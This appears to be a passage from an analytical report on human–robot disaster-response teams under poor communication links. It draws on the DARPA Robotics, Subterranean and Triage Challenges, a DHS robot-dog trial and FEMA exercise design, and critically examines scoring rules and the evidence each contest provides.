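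Some findings should carry over better than others. A pilot who sends normal messages while flying the wrong way gives an expert no more warning than a student would get, so silent failures will probably be hard for any crew. Recovery rates are much less certain. Training should raise them. Fatigue, which also affects real drone pilots, would lower them, as would the operator errors seen in robot contests.

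Disaster crews may also include people who have not worked together for months, or ever. Cooke describes an experiment with 39 all-human teams that returned to the drone simulator after 3 to 5 weeks or 10 to 13 weeks, some with the same members and some with new ones. Only the teams that had stayed together and taken the shorter break kept up their performance. The mixed teams' scores fell, although their teamwork improved.

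Laboratories could test fatigue more directly at little extra cost. In the Arizona State experiment, every crew faced the cyberattack at the end of its last mission. If half the crews instead faced it in the first mission of the second session, after the same training, comparing the two groups would show how much several hours of work reduce a crew's chance of noticing the attack.

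## Robot contests with deliberately restricted links

The laboratory crews worked with simulated vehicles and could usually reach one another by chat, but teams in two DARPA contests did mock disaster work with real robots over a poor link. In the Robotics Challenge (2013–15), a device between the operators and the robot throttled the data. In the Subterranean Challenge (2018–21), the robots went underground, where rock and concrete blocked radio signals. Robots have improved a great deal since then, but the contests left detailed records of what operators do when they receive only part of the robot's sensor data.

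### Good minutes and bad minutes

The Robotics Challenge held its Trials at a Florida speedway in December 2013, where sixteen robots attempted tasks such as driving a utility vehicle, climbing a ladder and closing valves. *On The Effects of The Variations In Network Characteristics* (Szabó, Rácz and colleagues, 2023) describes how a network emulator switched the link between a good mode and a bad mode every 60 seconds. The link carried 1 megabit per second with a delay of 50 milliseconds each way in the good mode, and 100 kilobits per second with a delay of 500 milliseconds each way in the bad mode.

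A slow link can cause delays that continue after its speed recovers. Suppose a robot keeps sending 1 megabit of pictures per second when the link slows down. After a full bad minute, 54 megabits are waiting. They remain waiting through the next good minute because new pictures use all of the link's capacity. Unless the software discards old pictures, the operator is now seeing events from almost a minute ago. According to Szabó and colleagues, several teams had not realised that a lower data rate causes such congestion, and the bad link hurt teams more than expected.

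DARPA's programme manager, Gill Pratt, had the opposite impression. In *Robots Compete in Disaster Scenarios*, published in Communications of the ACM, he says that teams coped with the link better than expected, and that robots in the top half made substantial progress even in the minutes when the link was bad. Both accounts could be right if the weaker teams had the network problems.

Despite the poor link, the winner of the Trials, the Japanese company SCHAFT, scored 27 of 32 points with a skilled operator who controlled the robot's movements directly. Even a round trip of 100 milliseconds can make remote control unstable, because operators overcorrect errors that they see late, according to *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (2023). But an operator can cope with delay by making a small movement and waiting to see the result, and no team at the Trials had to wait more than a minute for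 a better link.

On a gusty day at the Trials, the wind swung a door back and forth as robots tried to go through it. Seth Teller of the MIT team said the robots did worse when objects did not move slowly and predictably.

### Blackouts indoors

DARPA made teleoperation much harder for the Finals, held in California in June 2015. Krotkov and colleagues (2018) write in *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* that the organisers degraded the link to encourage supervised autonomy. *Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals*, by IWL, the company that made the emulators, describes the arrangement. The operators sat about a quarter of a mile from the course. A narrow link carried their commands and basic status data at all times. A wide link carried pictures and 3D scans from the robot, but once the robot entered the mock building through a door, it worked only in one-second bursts. The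 blackouts between bursts lasted up to 30 seconds at first, became shorter during the run, and stopped after 45 minutes.

| Stage | Direction | Data rate | Delay or interruption | Time to send a 100-kilobyte picture, without delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials, good minute | Both | 1 Mbit/s | 50 ms each way | 0.8 s |
| Trials, bad minute | Both | 100 kbit/s | 500 ms each way | 8 s |
| Finals, narrow link | Both | 9,600 bit/s | Always on | 83 s |
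| Finals, wide link outdoors | Robot to operators | 300 Mbit/s | None planned | Under 0.01 s |
| Finals, wide link indoors | Robot to operators | 300 Mbit/s | Blackouts of up to 30 s | Under 0.01 s, during a burst |

With 30-second blackouts, the wide link was open only 3% of the time but averaged nearly 10 megabits per second. Operators therefore had plenty of pictures, but the latest one could be half a minute old. Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge* notes that this stopped teams from driving their robots by remote control, as some had tried in the Trials.

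Some teams adapted to the emulator by compressing a full set of pictures and scans to send in a third of a second, then sending it repeatedly so that every burst would contain at least one complete set. Others sent tiny test messages and transmitted the real data only when one got through. Teams could also practise at a test site with the same type of emulator, which DARPA set up three months before the Finals.

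*NimbRo Rescue* (2018) describes another adaptation, in which one team put an extra computer on the robot's side of the emulator to store and forward data. The rules allowed this as a stand-in for the better onboard computers that DARPA expected in future. It would be less useful in a real disaster, where the weakest part of the link would probably be the radio between the robot and anything outside the building, so the extra computer would have to go in with the robot.

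The emulator never cut the narrow link, so the Finals tested lost-link procedures only by accident. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues report in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* that their team, WPI-CMU, lost contact for at least six minutes while its robot stood in front of the stairs, where the link should have been good. They understand that another robot, CHIMP, lost its link while driving and crashed the car, although its team could easily have programmed it to stop. Both teams had prepared thoroughly for the announced blackouts but not for unscheduled failures.

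### Why the robots failed

Crowe (2015), in *Why So Many Robots Struggled with the DARPA Challenge*, reports that only three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks, which included driving, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. This does not show how much the restricted link hurt performance, since no team repeated the indoor tasks with a good link. IWL noticed that the more successful robots tended to use the least data, which it took as a sign of greater autonomy. Another possible explanation is that operators ask for more pictures when their robot is stuck.

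Atkeson and colleagues asked teams to explain what had gone wrong. The top six teams had all made serious operator errors, each leading to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Time pressure seems to have contributed, since operators made mistakes when they hurried. The robots themselves never moved fast enough to lose their balance through speed alone.

The other causes varied. The winning team, KAIST, had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Another robot fell after misjudging the height of the ground by 4 centimetres. Three teams had software bugs that extensive tests in simulation and on copies of the course had not revealed. The WPI-CMU robot, an Atlas humanoid, typically ran for only hours or days before a part failed.

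Atkeson and colleagues conclude that better interaction between operators and robots is the most cost-effective way to improve performance. They recommend more training and practice, simpler controls, and software that catches errors. Their own robot had a run-time monitor that estimated the forces on its body and froze the robot when it was about to push itself over. This gave the operator time to step in and prevented several falls in practice and in the contest.

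The conclusion is plausible, but Atkeson and colleagues did not compare the costs of different improvements. They relied on voluntary reports from the teams, and the same six leading teams may well have had serious hardware and software faults too. Their evidence better supports the claim that operator errors were common than the claim that fixing them would be the best use of money.

For an independent study, *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2017), Norton, Ober and colleagues watched 20 of the 23 teams in their control rooms and all 23 robots on the course. They split each task into smaller steps, recorded attempts, times and critical incidents, and compared these with how each team controlled its robot. Teams tended to do better if they divided the work between operator and robot according to what each could do. It also helped to combine data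 from several sensors in one display, such as a camera image laid over a 3D scan, and to let operators change the viewpoint.

These are correlations among 20 teams that differed in many other ways, including their robots. Boston Engineering (2022), which summarizes the interaction research at the Trials and Finals, also links success to technique, training and simulating a movement before the robot performs it. It advises teams with many operators to use fewer or give each one a clear function.

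In 2015, a person normally had to point out each object before the robot worked out how to reach or grasp it. Later work has reduced this dependence for some tasks. Calvert (2026), in *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, traces the progress of IHMC, which came second in the Trials, from teleoperation in 2014–15 to humanoids that repeatedly go through doors fully automatically. Calvert still lists perception among the system's limitations, so the finding that small changes in surroundings can stop a robot may have held up better than the finding that robots need constant help.

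### One supervisor underground

The Subterranean Challenge allowed much less human help. Under the rules described in *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022), a small crew could prepare the robots at the entrance, but only one person, the *human supervisor*, could control them or see their data during the run. In the final, in September 2021, each team had 60 minutes to find 40 objects, including manikins, phones, backpacks and pockets of gas. A report scored a point if it named the right type of object and placed it within 5 metres of its true position. Each team could submit only a limited number of reports, which discouraged guessing.

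Tunnels and thick walls block radio waves, so DARPA did not need an emulator. Communication loss was also less clear-cut than in the Robotics Challenge. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021) notes that a robot that loses one of its connections usually has an unstable link rather than none. A lost-link timeout can miss an unstable link, as in the earlier ArduPilot rover example.

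Several teams had their robots drop small radio relays along the way to carry the signal around corners in the tunnel. Without relays, a robot has to walk back until it regains contact. At 1 metre per second, a robot that is 300 metres out of range spends ten minutes of a 60-minute run on the round trip.

Choosing where to drop a relay is harder than dropping it. Team Explorer used a rule based on distance, line of sight and signal strength. Australia's CSIRO Data61 team left the decision to its supervisor, which added to the supervisor's workload. *ASAP-MO* (2025) describes a later fleet of robots that still had this problem. Its operators had to set up the radio network before the experiment, which the paper says would be a limitation at a hazardous site such as a nuclear plant.

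CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61 tied for the highest score, with 23 of the 40 objects, and CERBERUS won on a tie-break. Team MARBLE, led by the University of Colorado, came third with 18. The team's report, *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023), accounts for all 40 objects.

| What happened to the object | Number |
|---|---|
| Scored from the robot's own report | 11 |
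| Scored after the supervisor corrected its position | 2 |
| Scored after the supervisor spotted it in the robot's video | 5 |
| Reported, but more than 5 metres from its true position | 1 |
| Passed by a robot, but missed by its software and by the busy supervisor | 3 |
| Passed by a robot that missed it and was out of radio contact | 3 |
| Never reached | 15 |

Terrain caused MARBLE far more trouble than the radio did. Its robots could not get through some narrow passages, and one that could climb stairs did not recognise stairs from above. Another slipped on a rock in the cave section and fell. DARPA had deliberately made some of the rock slippery, and many people who walked the course after the event also fell. A computer fault disabled a third robot.

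The link was better than Biggie and colleagues had expected. The robots stayed in contact over most of the area they explored and sent about 125 megabytes in the hour, or roughly 280 kilobits per second. That is almost 30 times the capacity of the narrow link in the Robotics Challenge. The team used the spare capacity to send the supervisor one video frame per second from its two walking robots. The supervisor used these frames to find the five objects that the detectors had missed.

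The supervisor took manual control five times after launching the robots, for a total of 18 minutes. Two of these interventions led to points, two from steering a robot into a narrow cave passage and six from driving another through thick fog in a tunnel. (One table in the report swaps these figures.) The robot in the tunnel could not plan a route through the fog by itself, but it continued on its own once it was out. An attempt to drive a robot down some stairs failed because its link kept dropping. If the link had been as bad in the foggy tunnel, the team would probably have lost a third of its score.

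### The same course with and without steering

In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) tried to find out how the CSIRO Data61 system would perform without its human supervisor, which a contest run cannot show. Only 12 of the paper's 16 search missions compare supervised robots with fully autonomous ones.

The other four were hour-long runs in natural caves in Queensland, which the team staged after DARPA cancelled its cave event. The robots found four objects in each run. They always had a supervisor, who drove them by hand for only 3.6% of the time. These results led Robinson and colleagues to suspect that the robots might manage alone.

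The 12 controlled missions took place over three days at a test site in Brisbane, with a new layout and 16 hidden objects each day. Three ground robots, or four in one pair of missions, had 30 minutes to search. Two expert operators each completed every layout twice, first with freedom to steer the robots and then limited to starting them and confirming the objects the robots reported. Safety staff with emergency stops followed the robots in both runs.

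| Layout | Operator | Objects found with steering | Objects found without steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | B | 16 | 13 |
| 2 | A | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | B | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | A | 15 | 14 |
| 3 | B | 16 | 16 |
| Total | | 90 of 96 | 79 of 96 |

Robinson and colleagues give the second total as 81, but the mission logs add up to 81 only if they include two objects confirmed after the 30-minute limit. With or without those objects, most of the difference between the two totals comes from one pair of runs. On the second layout, an obstacle had narrowed a passage, and a robot that got past it did not explore the area beyond. The operator thought that a short push or a couple of waypoints would have been enough. Without that pair of runs, the totals are 76 and 72.

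Steering helped in three pairs and made no difference in three. If steering had no effect, all three differences would still favour the same side one time in four, so the result is weak evidence that steering helps on average. It is still good evidence that a person can rescue a mission when the robots get stuck in a way their software does not recognise.

Operators rarely drove the robots directly. For 70% of the time in the steered runs they used *directed autonomy*, in which they marked areas to search first or assigned tasks, and the robots planned how to carry them out. The robots covered 17,714 square metres in total with steering and 15,937 without. The number of emergency stops was about the same, at two with steering and three without.

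The operators reported more mental demand, time pressure and effort in the runs with steering, and they took longer to look at what the robots had found. Images went unviewed for an average of 1 minute 43 seconds in those runs and 1 minute 8 seconds in the others.

The delay cancelled out the benefit of steering for the most important object, the survivor manikin. In the logs, steered robots detected it after 3 minutes 12 seconds on average, almost a minute sooner than unsteered ones. But the operators first looked at its image after 6 minutes 13 seconds in the steered runs and 5 minutes 56 seconds in the unsteered ones. In one steered run, a robot detected the manikin after 43 seconds and the operator looked at the image ten minutes later.

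Part of this delay may come from the study's design. The steered run always came first, so the operators already knew the layout when they checked images in the second run. They were also not told to review images as fast as possible. Alternating the order would have separated these effects.

The comparison is also weak evidence of how the robots would perform with a failing link. The team placed its radio relays in advance, and a person confirmed every detection, even in the runs that the paper calls fully autonomous. The human check was necessary because the detectors raised many false alarms. Robots that were cut off could have kept searching, but nobody would have known what they had found until they came back.

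### When the operator holds the team back

Atkeson and colleagues write that they first thought the robots were the problem in the Robotics Challenge, but by the end they blamed the operators. They also credit operators with the robots' good performance, and the later contest supports this second point. MARBLE's supervisor contributed directly to 7 of the team's 18 points by correcting positions or watching video. The two useful interventions led to 8 points, some of which may be among those 7.

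Operators can still do harm when they step in. One of the CSIRO Data61 operators recalled an earlier cave run in which they lost confidence in the robots, took control, and rolled them over, damaging hardware. After watching the unsteered runs in Brisbane, both operators said they trusted the robots more and would intervene less. Watching the robots work alone could therefore be a useful part of training, as long as new operators also see them get stuck.

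Fire crews would probably make more mistakes than the contest operators. The operators in the Robotics Challenge had practised for months, and the two in Brisbane had each taken part in about 100 runs with the same system. The contests were also easier in some ways, because the teams knew the types of object and the scoring rules in advance. No run took place in a storm, although the gusts at the Trials and the fog in the tunnel both caused trouble.

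The supervisor had the least attention to spare when several robots needed it at once, which is also when the fan-out formula predicts a queue. Better software could reduce some of that load without removing the supervisor. In the run where the manikin's image waited ten minutes, the operator looked at images of ropes, helmets and backpacks first. Software could have moved every possible survivor to the top of the list without adding to the operator's work.

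## Staged disasters with medics and emergency crews

DARPA's Triage Challenge held events in 2024, 2025 and 2026. *Triage* means sorting casualties by how urgently they need care. The casualties' condition could get worse during a run, whereas in the underground contest the objects stayed where the organisers had put them and nobody needed treatment. In the last event, medics worked alongside the machines to earn points, so the contest could test whether drones and robots help medics reach people in time.

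### Casualties on a schedule

About 500 volunteers, chosen from nearly 8,000 applicants, played the wounded in the 2026 final, according to TecnoAndroid's *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*. They wore fake injuries and blood. The organisers warmed the blood so that it would cool on the ground as real blood does, which affects how it appears on a thermal camera. Each volunteer also carried a box with an earpiece that signalled when the casualty was getting worse.

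DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) explain the schedule behind those signals. A casualty with life-threatening bleeding needs help within 5 minutes, and one with a life-threatening airway problem within 10. Each has a preset time after which nobody can save them. The casualties start to deteriorate 10 minutes into the run, when the medics may enter. If a medic arrives with enough time left to treat the injury, the casualty counts as treated. DARPA decides this by tracking the medics' positions, so the result depends on how quickly they reach the right people and shows little about how well they treat them.

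Volunteers cannot fake an abnormal pulse, so for the test of vital signs the organisers brought in athletes pedalling exercise bikes and endurance athletes whose hearts beat about 40 times a minute at rest. Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026) describes how the winning team's robot dogs measured these rates. A camera on the robot's arm films the forehead and cheeks, where each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin. Software then looks for the frequency of this change. At a pulse of 72 beats per minute, for example, the colour varies 1.2 times per second.

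The method needs a steady view of the face. With ten seconds of video, a simple frequency analysis can separate heart rates about 6 beats per minute apart, but with five seconds it can separate only rates about 12 apart. DARPA accepts an answer within 5 beats per minute of the true rate, so smoke that hides the face for half of a ten-second recording could spoil the measurement. Heavy bleeding could also spoil it by making the skin pale and reducing the blood flow that the camera relies on, and an athlete with a pulse of 40 does not reproduce these effects.

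### Component tests, then medics

The 2026 event began with four component tests, which DARPA calls *gates*. At the first, machines had 15 minutes to find casualties. At the second, they were given the casualties' positions and had five minutes to sort them by urgency. The third tested whether they could identify injuries, judge alertness and set priorities for evacuation. The fourth tested whether they could measure heart and breathing rates. The best four teams could go on to the runs with medics if they had a working display for the medics and had used full autonomy for at least 60% of each run through the first three gates.

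Testing the parts first makes a later failure easier to explain. If a team finds casualties quickly at the first gate but its medics still reach them late, the problem is probably the display, the radio or how the medics use the information.

The triage software had to work without help from its crew, who could not mark a person in an image or confirm or reject a category that the software proposed. In the flood search described earlier, an operator judges each alert before responders act on it, and a fire service would probably keep that check. The contest therefore tests the software harder than most rescue work would, but it does not test the crew that a fire service would use.

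In the runs with medics, five measures made up the score:

| Measure | Weight | What earned points |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties treated | 20% | Medics reaching urgent casualties in time |
| Rapid location | 25% | Machines locating casualties early |
| Rapid triage | 25% | Machines assigning the right urgency early |
| Evacuation priority | 15% | Correct priorities near the end of the run |
| Evacuation bonus | 15% | Choosing the right casualties for the first vehicles |

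A team could earn half of these points for the machines' speed alone, even if its medics never looked at the display. Only a fifth came directly from medics reaching people in time.

The location score also encourages doubtful reports. Every five seconds, DARPA counts the casualties found so far and subtracts half the number of false reports. It then adds up these counts over the run and divides by the maximum possible. If a detection has a probability p of being a real casualty, reporting it changes each later count by an average of

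p − ½(1 − p)

which is positive whenever p is above one third. A team that wanted the most points would therefore report something it thought was 60% likely to be a false alarm. A cap on the number of reports, which the teams did not know in advance, limited this. For medics, the cost of a false alarm can be much higher, since two minutes spent walking to an empty corner is a large part of the five minutes that a badly bleeding casualty has.

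At the fourth gate, the score was the number of correct heart and breathing rates divided by the number due, so a wrong rate counted the same as a missing one. A machine that could not detect a pulse could report a heart rate of 75 without lowering its score, but on a medic's phone that guess would look like a measurement.

### The crash and the night ambush

At the 2025 event in Georgia, the teams searched a mock aircraft crash and the scene of a night ambush, and their machines had to work with full autonomy. DARPA says that smoke, darkness and visual obstructions complicated the courses. Teams earned points for correct details about each casualty and lost points for some wrong ones. DARPA's *Systems Competition* gives a score for each run. If those scores follow the order in which the page names the scenarios, with the crash first, the seven teams that scored in both did as follows:

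| Team | Crash | Night ambush | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 536 | 192 | 728 |
| RoboScout | 383 | 247 | 630 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 267 | 279 | 546 |
| PRONTO | 321 | 162 | 483 |
| UAS-DTU | 109 | 278 | 387 |
| Chiron | 176 | 181 | 357 |
| AIR TAGS | 33 | 110 | 143 |

DART easily won the crash scenario but came fourth in the night scenario, where it scored 36% of its crash total. Coordinated Robotics and UAS-DTU, which placed fourth and sixth in the crash scenario, took the top two places at night. A rescue service that had seen only the crash results would have ranked the teams badly for night work.

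Darkness may not explain the results, because the two scenes also differed in layout and probably in their injuries and the number of points available. Each team's result on a course comes from a single run. Four of the seven teams scored higher at night, which would be surprising if darkness had been the main difficulty. To measure the effect of darkness, DARPA would have to run the same scene with the same casualties by day and by night.

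Scores from the first event also varied widely between runs. DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* reports that in 2024 DART scored 79, 61 and 106 in its three runs, while Coordinated Robotics scored 77, 52 and 91. Both did worst in the second run and best in the third, so the runs probably differed in difficulty. DART's best and worst scores differed by 45 points, while the two teams' scores in the same run never differed by more than 15. Anyone comparing medics with and without robots therefore has to give both groups the same scene or equally hard ones.

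### The final at Disaster City

The final took place from 5 to 13 November 2026 at Disaster City, a training centre near College Station, Texas. The four semi-finalists worked with two medics in two 25-minute scenarios, a tornado at an open-air market by day and an attack on a military base by night. The top two then competed at a mock infrastructure site with civilian and military casualties.

RoboScout, a team from the University of Maryland, won the $1.5 million prize. Its drones searched the open ground while three Boston Dynamics Spot robot dogs looked inside buildings and under vehicles. Coloured pins on the medics' phones and tablets showed where the casualties were and how urgently each needed help. DART, which used only drones and had won the two earlier events, came second. TecnoAndroid describes DART as very fast but able to assess each casualty only once.

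That difference may have mattered five minutes before the end of the final, when RoboScout's side stopped treatment to review the priorities and found three casualties with hidden internal bleeding. UA.News' *Команда из Мэриленда выиграла $1,5 млн в конкурсе DARPA* says these casualties had seemed stable at first. A single early assessment could have left them last in line for treatment.

RoboScout and its medics found every casualty the organisers had placed, while medics working without robots found about half, according to an Ars Technica report that Infobae and UA.News both cite.

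The published casualty counts differ. Infobae reports 54 for the tornado scene. TecnoAndroid first gives the same figure but later says that each semi-final scenario, including the tornado, had 34. One figure may belong to another course or include people who did not count towards the score. "About half" could therefore mean roughly 27 people or roughly 17, and it is unclear which run, or how many runs, the comparison covers. The shares of casualties found are more useful than the counts, but they are too imprecise for calculations.

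### What the medics' comparison can show

Finding everyone rather than half is a large improvement, and RoboScout's system probably helped its medics find people. But the assisted medics had several other advantages, so it is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the software.

In the runs with medics, DARPA allowed each team up to six crew members and ten active machines, while the two medics in the baseline worked alone. A fire chief with money for eight people might do better to send two medics and six searchers on foot. The reported results do not compare RoboScout with that alternative. A third group, with two medics and a pilot sending them ordinary drone video, would help separate the value of the learned components from the value of an aerial view.

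The drones could also search for ten minutes before the medics and ground robots arrived, while the casualties' conditions stayed fixed. This head start would be realistic where a drone can fly from a nearby station while the ambulance is still on the road, but not where the crew brings the drone in the same vehicle as the medics. If the unaided medics entered at the same time as the assisted ones, the comparison measured the effect of ten extra minutes of searching as well as that of better searching.

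The assisted and unaided runs may also have been poorly matched. Under the rules, each competitor was to get the same scenario, but DARPA also planned to randomise the types of casualty, and the rules do not describe the runs by unaided medics. Medics who searched the same scene twice would remember some of it, but if different medics did the two searches, one pair may simply have been better. The assisted medics also had at least an hour beforehand to learn their team's display.

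Only 18 runs with medics were scheduled. Each of the four semi-finalists was scheduled for two by day and two by night, and each finalist for one more. RoboScout would have made five of them. The casualties in one run are not separate tests, because a pair of medics who overlook a basement miss everyone in it. Fifty casualties in one scene are therefore much weaker evidence than five in each of ten scenes.

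The comparison supports the conclusion that a large, well-practised robot team helped two medics find more casualties than two medics found alone. Herschbach (2026), writing for the University of Maryland, quotes DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, as saying that the contest had "decisively proven" the superiority of human-machine teams, which is too strong a claim. There was no comparable run by machines alone, because only the medics could treat anyone, and none by a larger human team. The published results also cover only casualties found, not how many urgent casualties each group of medics reached in time, which is what a rescue service most needs to know.

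### Just under forty per cent

RoboScout's robots can move by themselves, but the team used manual control for almost 40% of each run. The robots may have needed that much help, but the scoring could also explain it.

A team that operated autonomously for at least 60% of a run with medics received 15 extra points. Reaching every urgent casualty in time was worth 20, so the bonus was worth as much as reaching three quarters of them. It therefore made sense to steer by hand where that helped, but for just under ten minutes of a 25-minute run, which is close to what RoboScout did. The team might have steered for longer without the bonus, or managed with less if manual steering had been limited to 20% of the run.

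The figure also measures how long an operator was near the controls, not how long each robot was under manual control. DARPA's timer ran whenever an operator stood close to the base station or touched the table that held the controllers, and it counted at least one second for each entry. If one person steered one robot dog through a doorway while the other machines searched on their own, that time still counted as manual. A log of each machine's commands would be a much better measure of how often the robots got stuck.

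The earlier contests showed that a person who steps in at the right moment can save a run. Limiting manual control makes teams use that help sparingly, which is a good way to encourage better autonomy. To measure how well a rescue team can perform, it would be better to let operators take control whenever they choose and record what they do.

### A bad first day

RoboScout's team leader, Derek Paley, said nothing worked on the first day of the final. The team retrained its models overnight, came second in the semi-final and then won. TecnoAndroid does not say what went wrong, but the retraining suggests that the learned components were at least part of the problem.

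The first day's result may be more relevant to a fire service, because a crew sent to a flood has no earlier scene with the same buildings, casualties and light to retrain on. Overnight retraining could be useful in a disaster that lasts a week, but the people who most need finding are usually trapped on the first day.

The semi-final scoring also hid bad runs, because it added only a team's best day score and best night score. Suppose a system has a 60% chance of working properly on each run, independent of the others. With two runs by day and two by night, it has an 84% chance of at least one good run in each pair and a 71% chance of at least one in both. With only one run by day and one by night, the chance that both are good is 36%. Real rescuers get one attempt, so the system with the highest score may not be their best choice.

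The overnight fix probably helped more at this site than it would in other disasters. RoboScout had trained its models on more than 4,000 colour images and 1,000 thermal and 3D images of injured people, plus synthetic ones. Jeremy Pamplin, the doctor who managed the contest for DARPA, said the teams' models still needed to be tested on data from real trauma patients, because they had learned mostly under simulated conditions. In the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage*, a RoboScout engineer says robots miss unusual cases that are absent from their training data, while people are good at recognising them.

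Tests with staged injuries could overstate or understate how well a detector works on real patients. A detector might learn to recognise the make-up, and then do worse on a real burn. It might also do better on real patients, whose movements and breathing change in ways that volunteers find hard to act. The contest cannot show which is true, because its test casualties were the same kind the teams had practised on.

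### Smoke but no storm

DARPA made the scenes hard to see. Its rules allow darkness, dust, fog, mist, smoke, contained fire, flashing lights and loud noise. Courses could be wet, and casualties might be partly hidden or lie under a thin layer of rubble. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* lists low light, smoke and fire among the difficulties in the runs with medics.

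DARPA's rules excluded extreme temperatures, uncontrolled fire and hazardous materials. Officials could delay a run for high wind or significant rain, or cancel it for lightning, rain, snow or wind, in which case the team might get another attempt. These rules protected the several hundred volunteers lying on the ground beneath the drones, and DARPA probably had no other safe option. They also meant that a storm could not lower a team's score. The simulated tornado scene at Disaster City had collapsed buildings and trapped casualties, but the drones searched it in weather that officials considered safe for flying.

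Teams could partly address this with a separate test, flying the same course in strong wind or rain over heated manikins instead of people and recording how many the drones still found. The test would not include medics, but it would show whether the drones could still provide the information that helped the medics in November.

The communications test was also limited. The rules for the 2026 triage final do not describe any deliberate jamming or delay, or data throttling like that in the Robotics Challenge. DARPA supplied a wireless network for each team, though the rules leave further network details to a separate operations guide.

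Teams had to work without the internet or cloud computing because DARPA expected access to both to be limited after a disaster. This ruled out designs in which a drone sends its pictures to a language model in a data centre. TecnoAndroid reports that RoboScout did much of its processing on the machines themselves. Teams still depended on the local network to carry reports from the machines to the base station, and then to the medics' phones and tablets.

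Some links may have failed without DARPA interfering with them. In the rules, DARPA warned that drones were more likely to lose contact indoors, where the usual return to the launch point could end in a crash. It told teams to set small drones that entered buildings to land where they were instead. A drone that landed on the course was not allowed to take off again during that run, so a team whose drone lost contact indoors would be without it for the rest of the run. Teams therefore had a reason to keep drones near doors and windows, or to leave the interiors to ground robots.

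Little is public about how well the communication links worked. RoboScout lists Wi-Fi and a separate 2.4 GHz radio in the specifications for an early version of its drone. Having two radios offers some protection, but many Wi-Fi networks also use the 2.4 GHz band, and if this one did, a single source of interference could disrupt both. It would have been useful to disconnect the medics' display halfway through some runs of the contest. Medics who had already studied the map might have carried on almost as well, while others might have stopped and waited for it to return.

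### A robot dog and mesh radios in El Paso

In a smaller trial, the US Department of Homeland Security brought first responders to El Paso, Texas, to assess a mobile mesh network and a four-legged robot called Cerberus together. Both products were already on sale. Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026) carries the department's account.

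Cerberus uses the same Spot platform as RoboScout's dogs and adds cameras, an arm, radios and room for environmental sensors. Responders direct it from a distance to inspect places that may be dangerous. The department intended it for tactical teams deep inside buildings with unreliable radio coverage and for bomb technicians who need to examine something without walking up to it.

A mesh network could extend the signal in both cases, but the robot may lose its only link if a responder walks away with one of the network's radios. This could happen even if the robot's own radio still works and nobody near it has moved.

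The department's announcement describes the purpose of the trial but reports no measurements. To collect evidence of reliability during such a visit, the department could place radios at fixed points in a building and have each responder drive the robot along the same route. It could record the delay and the longest outage on each floor, and how often the responder had to stop. It could then remove one radio without warning to test whether the network finds another route and what the robot does if there isn't one. Responders' opinions would still be valuable because they know which tasks come up in their work, but they cannot judge from one good demonstration how often the link will fail.

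Longer exercises reveal other problems, because a 25-minute run ends before a battery change, a shift change or an out-of-date map can cause much trouble. On the second day of a flood, a blocked road may have reopened and a building marked as safe may have shifted, but the new crew has only the map and a short handover to rely on. In the European TRADR project, which ran from 2013 to 2017, firefighters and researchers repeatedly sent ground robots and drones into mock industrial accidents, adding to a shared picture of the site each time.

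### Writing a failure into the script

US emergency agencies have a standard method for planning exercises, the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program of the federal emergency agency FEMA. Planners first decide what they want to practise or find out. They then write a *master scenario events list*, a timetable of the planned events and the response they expect to each. During the exercise, *controllers* keep people safe and introduce planned events, called *injects*, while *evaluators* watch and take notes.

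For the flood search described earlier, part of the list might look like this:

| Minute | Inject | Expected response | What evaluators record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | A controller cuts the drone's control link | Pilot notices, warns the crew and follows the drone's lost-link procedure | Time until the pilot notices, and where the drone goes |
| 20 | The video shows a person in haze whom the detector misses | Operator spots the person, or marks the area as unsearched | Whether anyone checks the area again |
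| 28 | The medics' tablets lose their network | Coordinator reads out locations by voice radio | Wrong locations, and delay in reaching each casualty |
| 35 | A second street floods | Coordinator changes the search area | Time until the drone or a boat is on its way |

How a controller introduces a failure affects what the exercise can measure. The simplest way is to tell the pilot that the radio is dead, which tests what the pilot decides to do but not whether the pilot would have noticed the failure. To test whether a crew will notice, the controller has to introduce the failure without warning. In the Arizona State experiments, crews did worst against an attack that left the messages looking normal, and announcing the failure would have removed that difficulty.

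An unannounced failure needs more preparation. A safety pilot should have a second, independent control link, and the area beneath the drone should be empty. Controllers can weaken the signal at the control station, which is safer than transmitting interference that might affect other people's radios. They also need an agreed phrase for a real emergency, so that nobody mistakes a volunteer's real injury for part of the script.

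Tucker (2026), in *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous*, describes a medic treating a manikin with a severed arm at a mock 13-vehicle crash in Virginia. As the medic prepared a tourniquet, blood suddenly spurted from the manikin's thigh. A controller could time the medic's response to this inject, or added complication, with a stopwatch and repeat it identically for the next medic.

How an exercise is recorded matters as much as its script. Suppose the link fails 12 minutes into the exercise. The pilot announces it 25 seconds later and the drone lands safely at 13:10, but nobody sends another searcher to the unfinished area until 16:40. The drone's log would show that its lost-link procedure worked, while the team's log would show that the search stopped for four minutes and 40 seconds. For most of that time, everyone was safe but no one had taken over the search.

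The Triage Challenge is a good model for recording a staged disaster. Active machines reported their positions at least once a second, and the organisers tracked the medics, time-stamped every casualty report and received a copy of what the base-station screens showed. With those records, an analyst can tell whether a casualty waited because the drone had not found them, because the report had not arrived, or because the medic had gone to someone else first.

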